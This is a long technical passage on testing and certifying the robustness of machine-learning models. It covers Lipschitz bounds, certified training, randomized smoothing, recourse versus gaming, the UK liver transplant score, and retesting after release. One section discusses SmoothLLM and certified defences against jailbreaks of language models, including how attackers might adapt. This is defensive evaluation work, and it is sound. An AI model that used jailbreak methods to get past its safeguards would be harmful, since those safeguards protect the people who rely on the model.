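The $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for an input change that lowers the highest score and raises another at the same time, with distance measured in a straight line. If $L = 1$ and the two highest scores are 1.2 and 0.5, no input change shorter than 0.49 can change the predicted class.

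A small $L$ isn't useful by itself. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by 100 makes $L$ 100 times smaller, but it shrinks the gap between the scores by the same factor, so $R$ stays the same. Training therefore has to reward large gaps as well as correct answers, which lowers accuracy. *LiST* (2026) notes that the rigid constraint often prevents networks from producing the large gaps they need.

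In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet. One classified 57.0% of photographs correctly, and 41.2% of all photographs were both classified correctly and had a guaranteed radius of at least 36/255 (about 0.14). Another, trained for a radius of 1, classified 41.0% correctly and certified 22.4%. Unrestricted networks exceed 80% accuracy on this task.

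Scale helped more at the larger radius, where the best earlier result in the comparison was 14.2%. At the smaller radius, the new network gained only half a point over an earlier network with 86 million parameters, which had reached 40.7% with the help of synthetic training images. The new network didn't use such images.

Brau and colleagues point out that standard attention layers, which are central to modern language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed replacements, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guaranteed radii comparable to those of other image networks. They also stress that a certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, so a network that is confidently wrong about an image will give the same wrong answer for every image within the certified radius.

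### Adversarial and certified training

Adversarial training teaches the model to withstand attacks by including them in training. It looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the loss $\ell$, a measure of how wrong the output is, small even after the worst permitted change:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|a\|_p \le r} \ell\big(f_\theta(x + a),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The training software usually can't find the exact maximum loss, so it runs an attack of several steps on each training input. With ten attack steps, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation. The resulting model runs as fast as before, but there is no guaranteed limit on how far it responds. As Brau and colleagues explain, the attack may miss the worst change, so training minimises a loss that can be lower than the true worst case. They describe a long series of defences that worked against known attacks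 but failed against stronger or better-tuned ones.

Certified training replaces the attack with a bound that is never too low. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes a common method that uses interval bounds. A layer with weights $W$ turns a box with centre $x$ and half-widths $r$ into one with centre $Wx$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. This takes little enough computation to repeat at every training step.

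Suppose the true worst-case loss for an image is 2.0, an attack finds a loss of 1.4, and the interval bound is 3.1. Adversarial training uses 1.4, so it may leave a failure in place. Because certified training uses 3.1, it penalizes the network partly for failures that can't happen. That extra penalty makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate. The developer still has to run a verifier on the finished network, because training doesn't make every bound tight enough to prove a prediction stable.

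Both methods assume that the right answer stays the same throughout the range. That assumption is reasonable for cosmetic edits to a bot's profile, but not for a fall in a patient's blood pressure. Cheon and colleagues add that training can rarely enforce realistic rules about how features change together, so a tester should check the finished model against the full interaction model.

### Randomized smoothing

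Randomized smoothing turns a measured rate under random noise into a worst-case bound. It works with any classifier, even through black-box access, because it wraps the existing model $f$ in a new one, $g$. The new classifier adds noise to the input many times and returns the class that $f$ predicts most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

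The noise is normally distributed and independent for each feature, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if $f$ predicts the leading class with probability at least $p > 0.5$ under this noise, then $g$ returns the same class for every input within a straight-line distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

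Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33, so $R = 1.16$.

The proof uses the worst possible $f$ consistent with $p$. Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noise, and the leading class loses votes fastest if the boundary is flat and the input moves straight towards it. In that case, a move of length $t$ lowers the leading class's share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - t/\sigma)$, and for any other $f$ consistent with $p$ the share is at least this high. If the share starts at 99% and $\sigma = 0.5$, it is still at least 91% after a move of 0.5, and cannot fall to 50% before a move of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from $p$ alone.

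The guarantee applies to $g$. A tiny change to the input may still change $f$'s answer, so an operator who wants the protection has to deploy $g$.

Since nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the input and note the class that $f$ predicts most often.
2. Draw 100,000 new copies and count how many, $k$, get that class.
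3. Calculate the one-sided lower confidence bound $p = B_\alpha(k,\, n-k+1)$ with $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$.
4. If $p$ is above 0.5, report the class and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise, abstain.

The second sample has to be new because reusing the draws used to select the class would bias the estimate upwards. If the model assigns that class to 99,000 of the 100,000 copies, the lower bound is 0.989 and the radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ is 1.15.

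Even when every copy gets the same class, the radius is limited, because a finite sample can't show that $p$ is 1. The table covers this case, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.001$.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound $p$ | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Each certificate can be wrong with probability up to $\alpha$. Among 50,000 certified images, up to 50 false certificates are therefore possible on average.

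### What smoothing costs

The 100,000 queries took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Ordinary predictions are faster, because finding the leading class takes fewer copies than measuring its share precisely. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker who can't change the class may still be able to force the classifier to abstain by moving an input to where the vote is nearly tied, so the operator needs a plan for those cases.

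More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of photographs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| Radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy without a required radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

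(The paper also lists 19% at a radius of 2 for $\sigma = 0.5$. That must be a mistake, because this noise level can't certify more than 1.91 with 100,000 copies.)

These results are from 2019, but the smoothed classifier's 37% at a radius of 1 is still well above the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues report for their much larger Lipschitz-limited network. However, the smoothed classifier needs 100,000 queries per certificate and its guarantee is probabilistic, while the Lipschitz-limited network gives a deterministic guarantee from one query.

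The base model usually has to be trained on noisy images, so smoothing an existing model without retraining it may fail. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that a 2019 smoothing method certified 10.6% of small photographs when the base model was trained without noise and 55.7% when it was trained with noise. Guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time.

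The same paper reports that its new method certifies images nearly ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing and certifies a much larger share of them. At a radius of 3, its certified accuracy is 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for the best older method in the paper's table. These radii measure the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, so they aren't comparable with Cohen and colleagues' radii. The method passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network. That approximation can be wrong, so a buyer should ask for a proof that its error is bounded before treating the result as a guarantee.

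Smoothing can also stop a model from ever predicting a class that covers only a small region. Suppose a model raises an alert only when a measurement is within 0.2 of a particular value. With $\sigma = 0.5$, only 31% of noisy copies trigger an alert even when the input is exactly at that value, so the smoothed model never raises one. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites research showing that smoothing shrinks decision regions and makes accuracy uneven across classes. An operator should compare each class's accuracy before and after smoothing.

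Finally, the guarantee uses only one measure of distance. Brightening every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by one level out of 255 is a change of length 1.52, outside a radius of 1.16, although nobody would notice it. A change of the same length could also turn one black pixel light grey. Normally distributed noise is even less suitable for a loan application, where it would produce impossible values such as 0.37 of a savings account. Researchers have developed versions for discrete changes and for rotating or shifting an image, but each needs its own noise and proof.

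### Smoothing for text and language models

Text versions of smoothing alter words or characters at random instead of adding numerical noise. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models that classify text or solve maths problems. It uses a model to shorten the input to its most important words, then generates 1,000 copies with some of those words replaced by synonyms. It discards copies whose meaning seems to have drifted and returns the most common answer to the rest. The certificate is the number of words someone could replace without changing that answer.

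If a copy retains none of the replaced words, the proof treats it as unaffected. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that a copy retains at least one replaced word, and $\gamma$ the largest probability that the answer then differs. With two possible answers, the leading one is safe if its share $p$ satisfies

$$p - \gamma\Delta > 0.5.$$

Suppose a shortened message has ten words, each copy retains two, and $p = 0.85$. $\Delta$ is then 0.2 for one replaced word and 0.38 for two. If $\gamma = 1$, the most cautious value, the certificate covers one replaced word. But Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to roughly $p$, which would extend the certificate to two. That choice assumes the model's answer is independent of whether a copy retains a replaced word, which the method does not ensure.

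More seriously, the proof requires copies that don't retain a replaced word to stay the same. CluCERT looks up synonyms for the original words, so replacing a word can also change the synonym that appears in those copies. The guarantee also covers only the shortened text, and changing a word in the full message might change which words the model selects. The reported averages of 1.58 words for film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for maths problems are therefore better read as estimates of stability than as proven limits. They come from ChatGPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

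SmoothLLM, from 2023, uses a similar vote against jailbreaks. It randomly alters characters in several copies of the prompt, checks whether most of the replies are harmful, and returns a reply that agrees with the majority. Its original certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured this on two small models and found that success declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. Their certificate assumes only that the jailbreak fails with at least a stated probability, which they estimate from measured attacks. If each altered copy stops the jailbreak with probability $\alpha$, the vote among $N$ copies stops it with probability

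$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t\,(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$ and ten copies, the vote stops a jailbreak 99.99% of the time. But a rate averaged over many jailbreaks can't safely replace each jailbreak's own $\alpha$. If nine in ten jailbreaks always fail after alteration and the tenth always works, the average is also 0.9, but the vote stops only 90% of them.

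Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. An operator could use their calculation to choose the number of copies for known jailbreaks, but it provides no worst-case guarantee against new ones.

### When a prediction responds too little

A developer who finds too many fixed predictions has to make the model more responsive. Selecting among equally accurate models can work here too, if the developer chooses a more responsive one. The developer can also remove features that people can't change, as Cheon and colleagues suggest for their rearrest model, though the retrained model may rely more on correlated features.

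Adding a feature that people can change may help more. In the example with 150 applicants, the most accurate model denied 42 people who had no way to change their inputs. Suppose the lender adds a record of whether each applicant has paid rent on time for the past six months. Eighteen of the 42 had, and 12 of those repaid their loans. Only 3 of the other 24 repaid. The lender can now approve the 18, which raises the model's accuracy from 68% to 72%, and the other 24 can qualify by paying their rent on time. The lender can't tell from these figures whether those who do so will also repay their loans, because that is a causal question.

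Measures that stop people from gaming a model can also stop them from earning a better result. If a lender removes every feature that applicants can change, nobody can game the model, but every denial becomes permanent. A Lipschitz limit can have the same effect. Suppose an applicant's score is −2, approval requires a positive score, and $L$ is 1. If everything she can do amounts to a change of at most 1.5, her score can't rise above −0.5. This proves that she can't game the model, but also that she can't earn approval. Similarly, if a bot detector is impossible to game, a real person whom it misclassifies as a bot can't change the result and needs a way to appeal to a human.

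To avoid this, a developer can write two action sets, one for gaming and one for real improvement, and set a limit for each:

$$\rho_{\text{gaming}}(x) \le \tau_1, \qquad \rho_{\text{improvement}}(x) \ge \tau_2.$$

A model should pass both tests. If the same change belongs in both sets, no adjustment to the model can tell the two cases apart, but better measurement might. For example, an applicant can easily overstate her savings on a form or borrow money for a day to raise her balance. If the lender uses a six-month average balance confirmed by her bank, both tricks become much harder, while real saving still counts.

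### Testing the changed model

After any of these changes, the developer has to rerun the full test, including the parts that the old model passed, because retraining can alter predictions unrelated to the original problem. Removing or adding a feature also changes the interaction model, so the old list of reachable inputs may no longer be valid. Even if the features are the same, the final test needs new draws that the developer didn't use to choose or adjust the model. Inputs that exposed earlier failures are worth keeping as extra checks, but the developer can't use them to estimate the failure rate.

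The new results should include counts as well as percentages, because changing the model also changes who receives each prediction. Suppose 20% of 1,000 denied applicants had fixed predictions before the repair, and 15% of 1,600 have them afterwards. The percentage has fallen, but the number of people with no route to approval has risen from 200 to 240.

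## Reporting the result and testing again after release

A buyer, regulator or doctor can't judge a rate without knowing how the tester measured it. The table shows what a report should contain, using an invented hospital that has bought a model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The hospital wants to know how often ordinary measurement error makes the model raise a false alarm. The setting comes from an example by Cheon and colleagues, but the sample and results are made up.

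| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.2, with an alert at a predicted risk of 0.30 and the hospital's own software for filling in missing values |
| Population | Patients without sepsis whom the model didn't flag, picked at random from last month's records: 200 on general wards and 200 in intensive care |
| Interaction model | Systolic blood pressure changes by up to 5 mmHg and bilirubin (a waste product in the blood) by up to 10%, in either direction; nothing else changes |
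| Distribution over changes | Uniform and independent, with one draw per patient |
| Target output | "Sepsis" |
| Threshold | An average rate of 10% in each group |
| Confidence and correction | 95% for both claims together, so 97.5% for each (Bonferroni) |
| Power | 70% for a group whose true rate is 5% |
| Result | Wards: 4 of 200, upper limit 5.0%. Intensive care: 14 of 200, upper limit 11.5% |
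| Verdict | Wards: below 10% for these changes. Intensive care: inconclusive |

The verdict should include the words "for these changes", because the upper limit of 5.0% covers only the changes tested. If the hospital's blood-pressure cuffs are often wrong by 10 mmHg, the limit doesn't apply to those errors. The report should therefore give the source of the 5 mmHg figure, including whether the hospital measured it or guessed.

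The verdict is also about an average, so it doesn't show whether a few patients account for most of the false alarms. The entry for a language model should include the instructions, the temperature and any judge that labels the replies.

Counts are more useful than percentages alone because a reader can use them to recalculate the limits at another confidence level. The tester should also list any tests she ran but left out of the report. If she tested five wards and reported only the best two, a correction for two tests is too weak.

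A percentage of fixed predictions conveys little on its own, as two versions of the rearrest study by Cheon and colleagues show. Both versions used the same 29,400 defendants. The early version reports fixed predictions for 15,986 of the 18,614 people who the model predicted would be rearrested, or 86%. The later version, which used different features and different rules for how they could change, reports only 5,084 people with fixed predictions. The early version also used 20 draws per person and described that as enough, although a threshold of 0.1 requires at least 29.

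### The liver transplant score

The UK's system for allocating donated livers illustrates why a verdict has to include its assumptions. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the system has matched livers to adult patients nationwide since 2018 and is meant to give each liver to the patient who will benefit most. It ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, which is a patient's predicted survival over five years with a transplant minus their predicted survival over the same period without one.

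Each prediction adds up the patient's chances of still being alive at successive times:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_0(t)^{\exp(\beta \cdot (x - \mu))}.$$

Here $S_0(t)$ is the chance that a reference patient survives to time $t$, $\mu$ describes that patient, and $\beta$ contains the weights for features such as age and blood results. A higher exponent means shorter predicted survival.

The score has separate models for patients with and without cancer, so it uses four models. A cancer diagnosis switches the patient to different weights and a different reference patient, and the formula doesn't ensure that her predicted survival will fall. Suppose a patient's predicted survival is 900 days without a transplant and 1,600 with one, for a score of 700. If a cancer diagnosis changes these predictions to 1,100 and 1,550, her score drops to 450 and other patients overtake her.

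Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, found that a patient's predicted survival under the score could increase when the patient got cancer. Cheon and colleagues then tested whether their method would have caught the problem. They simulated 1,000 patients aged 30 to 80 without cancer, added cancer to each patient's inputs, and checked the model that predicts survival without a transplant. The correct response was a fall in predicted survival, and they counted a violation when the rate of correct responses was below 0.01.

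They used three interaction models. One changed only the features that describe the cancer, another added variation in laboratory results, and the last added complications such as kidney trouble. For patients aged 40 to 59, the violation rate was around 10% under the model with laboratory variation and over 50% under each of the other two. A report that gave only one of these figures would mislead its readers.

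The low figure is probably the least reliable, because the simulated laboratory variation resembles a failing liver. This resemblance would tend to lower predicted survival and so hide the effect of the cancer diagnosis.

The test also counts only extreme failures as violations. A patient whose predicted survival rises in half the draws has a correct-response rate of 0.5, so the test doesn't count her. If the requirement is that cancer must never raise predicted survival, a single draw in which it rises proves, without a p-value, that the model breaks the requirement for that patient.

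### Combining several interaction models

Cheon and colleagues give two rules for reaching one verdict from several interaction models, and the right one depends on whether the target output is desirable.

| Target output | What a rate below τ means | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome, such as loan approval | The person has almost no route to it | Flag the prediction if the test shows this under any interaction model |
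| Unwelcome, such as "human" for a bot | The prediction is hard to game | Certify the prediction only if the test shows this under every interaction model |

Only flagging needs a correction for multiple tests, since certifying requires every test to reject.

A prediction that the tester doesn't flag may still be unsafe. In the liver test, Cheon and colleagues flagged only 12% of patients aged 40 to 59, even though two of the interaction models gave violation rates above 50%. Without a correction, the "flag if any" rule would have flagged more than half of this group, because it flags every patient who fails under at least one model. They explain that the test had too little power for most of these violations to remain significant after Holm's correction. The 12% is therefore best read as the share of patients for whom they had strong evidence of a violation, and the report should give the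 rate under each interaction model next to it.

Both rules also depend on who chooses the interaction models. A developer could get a certificate easily by including only mild changes, and a critic could block any certificate by adding an absurd one. The parties should agree on the list, and on a reason for each entry, before anyone queries the model.

Sometimes the uncertainty is about a number, so the list of interaction models is infinite. Suppose doctors believe that between 20% and 60% of newly diagnosed patients go into hospital. If $h$ is this share, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ are the rates for patients in and out of hospital, then

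$$\rho = h\rho_1 + (1-h)\rho_0.$$

This is a straight line in $h$, so its highest and lowest values are at the ends of the range, 20% and 60%. If nothing else about the interaction model varies, testing these two values covers every value in between. Testing only the ends isn't enough when the rate can rise and fall again between them, as it might if the uncertain number were the size of a change.

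### Checking a published test against its own settings

A full report lets readers find mistakes, such as the one in the liver test. The test's stated settings are 30 draws per patient, $\tau = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. Even if predicted survival never falls in 30 draws, the p-value is $0.99^{30}$, or 0.74, so the test could not have flagged any patient. The paper's formula requires at least 299 draws for one interaction model. With three models and Holm's correction, at least one model needs 408 draws.

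The third version of the paper still has these settings. The researchers may have used more draws or a higher threshold than they state, but the threshold would have to be about 13% for 30 draws to be enough. Until they correct the settings, the flagged percentages are hard to interpret. Attia and colleagues had already found the underlying problem with the score, so it doesn't depend on these percentages.

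Cheon and colleagues also report violations for 99.9% of patients under 39 and 74% of those over 60. If ages were spread evenly from 30 to 80, the cohort would contain only about 200 patients in their thirties, and a single exception would lower the rate to 99.5%. The 99.9% must therefore be something other than the share of these patients with violations, perhaps an average over repeated runs. Reporting the counts would have made this clear.

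The even spread of ages also means that an overall rate for the cohort would be a poor estimate of the rate for the real waiting list. Weighting each year of age equally across the three age groups gives an overall rate of about 55%. If 60% of the patients were aged 40 to 59, 10% were younger and 30% were older, the same group rates would give about 39%.

Finally, the test covers only one part of the score, while the scheme ranks patients by the whole score. An early version of the paper tested both the part and the whole. For middle-aged patients, the model of survival after a transplant had more violations than the model of survival without one, but the final score had few. Younger and older patients could still lose priority after getting cancer. A tester should check the output that people use to make decisions, and test the components separately only to find the cause of a problem.

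### What law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for high-risk systems, including many used in credit scoring, hiring and medical devices. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must make their systems as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and protect them against inputs designed to cause mistakes. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs.

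Article 15 doesn't set a maximum flip rate or any other numerical limit. Article 9 requires providers to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test against them. The provider therefore has to choose $\tau$ and be able to defend it. The duties start on different dates for stand-alone systems and for AI built into regulated products. Legislators can move these dates, so a provider should check the current text of the Act.

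ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which include the proofs and bounds described earlier. Both parts explain how to assess robustness, but the user decides what level is acceptable.

A European standard can carry more legal weight if the EU lists it in its Official Journal as a harmonised standard for the Act. If a provider follows the standard, its system is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Before relying on this presumption, a provider should check whether the listing covers Article 15 and whether the standard sets a limit or only a procedure.

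A buyer can't infer a flip rate from a statement that a product complies with the Act or with ISO/IEC 24029. Two compliant products could have flip rates of 1% and 8%, if each provider had justified its threshold for the intended use. The buyer needs the full report to compare them.

### When a result expires

A test result no longer applies once the model or the population changes. The liver score has changed several times. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates on 4 October 2022. On 23 May 2023, it set the weight for being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer. For a patient already in hospital, this can change the prediction before a cancer diagnosis, which the liver test compares with the prediction after the diagnosis. A report on the score has to state which set of estimates the tester used.

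After changing a model, the operator should publish whether the change worked. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a statement by patient groups, says that monitoring had led to an adjustment for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a common liver cancer. The groups asked whether the adjustment had worked as intended. A before-and-after test on the same simulated patients would quickly answer part of that question, but only records of real offers and deaths can show whether cancer patients now do better.

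The scheme has since had a wider review. British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to comment on whether the scheme should continue in its current form. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* reports that the review is complete and will be implemented next. If this produces a new score, the operator should repeat the cancer test on it before it replaces the old one.

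A model can also become unreliable while its parameters stay the same. A hospital may start using it for children, or a new laboratory machine may produce noisier readings. People may learn how to game it. The tester then has to revise the population or the interaction model, because rerunning the old test on the same data would give the same result.

### Predictions that change later inputs

Sometimes the model causes the change. Researchers call a prediction performative when acting on it alters the cases the model later receives. For example, a lender's refusal may push an applicant into using more of her credit card limit, which makes the next refusal more likely. An interaction model that includes only the applicant's own actions would leave out this effect. The tester can add it as a downstream effect, but first has to find out whether it occurs.

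*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a search engine that predicts whether a page is news. The model has learned that people click on news pages more often. If the search engine features pages that the model predicts are news, those pages get more clicks, which makes the model more confident that they are news.

Comparing today's predictions with tomorrow's can't reveal this feedback, because the two are nearly always correlated anyway. Switching the model off would give a cleaner comparison, but other software may depend on it. Wager and colleagues instead add a small random number $\nu$ to each prediction before the system uses it. Since $\nu$ is unrelated to anything else about the page, it can be related to tomorrow's prediction only through feedback. If the feedback is linear, its strength is

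$$\hat b = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat y_{t+1}, \nu_t)}{\operatorname{Var}(\nu_t)},$$

where $\hat y_{t+1}$ is tomorrow's prediction before any new noise. If $b = 0.3$, raising today's prediction by 0.1 raises tomorrow's by 0.03. The effect builds up over time. A page that would get a steady prediction of 0.5 without feedback settles at $0.5/(1-0.3)$, or about 0.71.

Small noise disturbs the system less but makes feedback harder to detect. The standard error of $\hat b$ is about

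$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of } \hat y_{t+1}}{\sigma_\nu \sqrt{n}}.$$

Suppose tomorrow's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the experiment covers 10,000 pages. The standard error is then 0.2, too large to detect a $b$ of 0.3 reliably. But if today's prediction explains 96% of the variance in tomorrow's, the tester can subtract the part it explains, which reduces both the standard deviation of the predictions and the standard error to 0.04.

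Real feedback may have jumps, for instance if the search engine features only pages with predictions above 0.8, so Wager and colleagues also fit a flexible curve instead of a single slope. Fitting the curve requires many pages with predictions near the jump, because the noise is too small to move other pages across it. They assume that feedback adds to what the prediction would otherwise have been and depends only on that page's previous prediction. If featuring one page takes clicks from another, comparing each page with its own noise will miss the effect on the other page.

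The method is easier to justify for search results than for decisions about people. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 changes about 0.8% of decisions at any cut-off. Among 10,000 loan applicants, about 80 would get a different decision, and some of them would be refused because of the noise. A lender could apply the noise only to low-stakes uses, such as the order in which staff review applications, but this would not measure the feedback from refusals.

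### A retesting schedule

The triggers below are a reasonable starting point. The operator should write them into the original report so that nobody has to argue later about whether a change was large enough to matter.

| Trigger | What to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| New parameters, features, cut-off or data-processing software | Repeat the full test with new draws | Before release |
| New site, device or group of users | Test a sample from the new population | Before use there |
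| A supplier updates a hosted language model | Repeat the rewording test, including the unchanged prompts | Before switching, or at once if the supplier gives no notice |
| The share of cases near the cut-off doubles | Measure the flip rate again | Within a month |
| Scores cluster just above the cut-off, or the rules leak | Revise the action set and its costs, then test for gaming | Within a week |
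| The feedback estimate is clearly above zero | Add the feedback to the interaction model and retest | Within a month |
| A complaint or accident reveals a change that the list omits | Add the change and repeat the affected tests | At once if people could be harmed |
| None of these | Repeat the test on recent cases | Every three months if people have a reason to game the model, otherwise every year |

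Frequent retesting creates a multiple-testing problem. If the true rate is exactly at the threshold, each test at $\alpha = 0.05$ has up to a 5% chance of a false pass, and 12 independent monthly tests have up to a 46% chance of at least one. An operator who keeps testing a failed model until it passes will eventually get a pass by luck. After a failure, the operator should change the model or its use before testing again.

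The opposite mistake is to treat every inconclusive result as a failure. At the sepsis test's 70% power, a model with a true rate of 5% would pass 12 monthly tests in a row only about 1% of the time. The schedule should include a planned response to an inconclusive result, such as a single larger test with new draws and a stricter confidence level.

A model can also get worse and still pass. If the sepsis model raised 4 false alarms in 200 draws last year and 11 this year, it would still pass at the 10% threshold. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, a rise at least this large would happen only about 6% of the time. That is a good reason to look at the 11 cases and run the next test sooner, although it doesn't prove that the rate changed.
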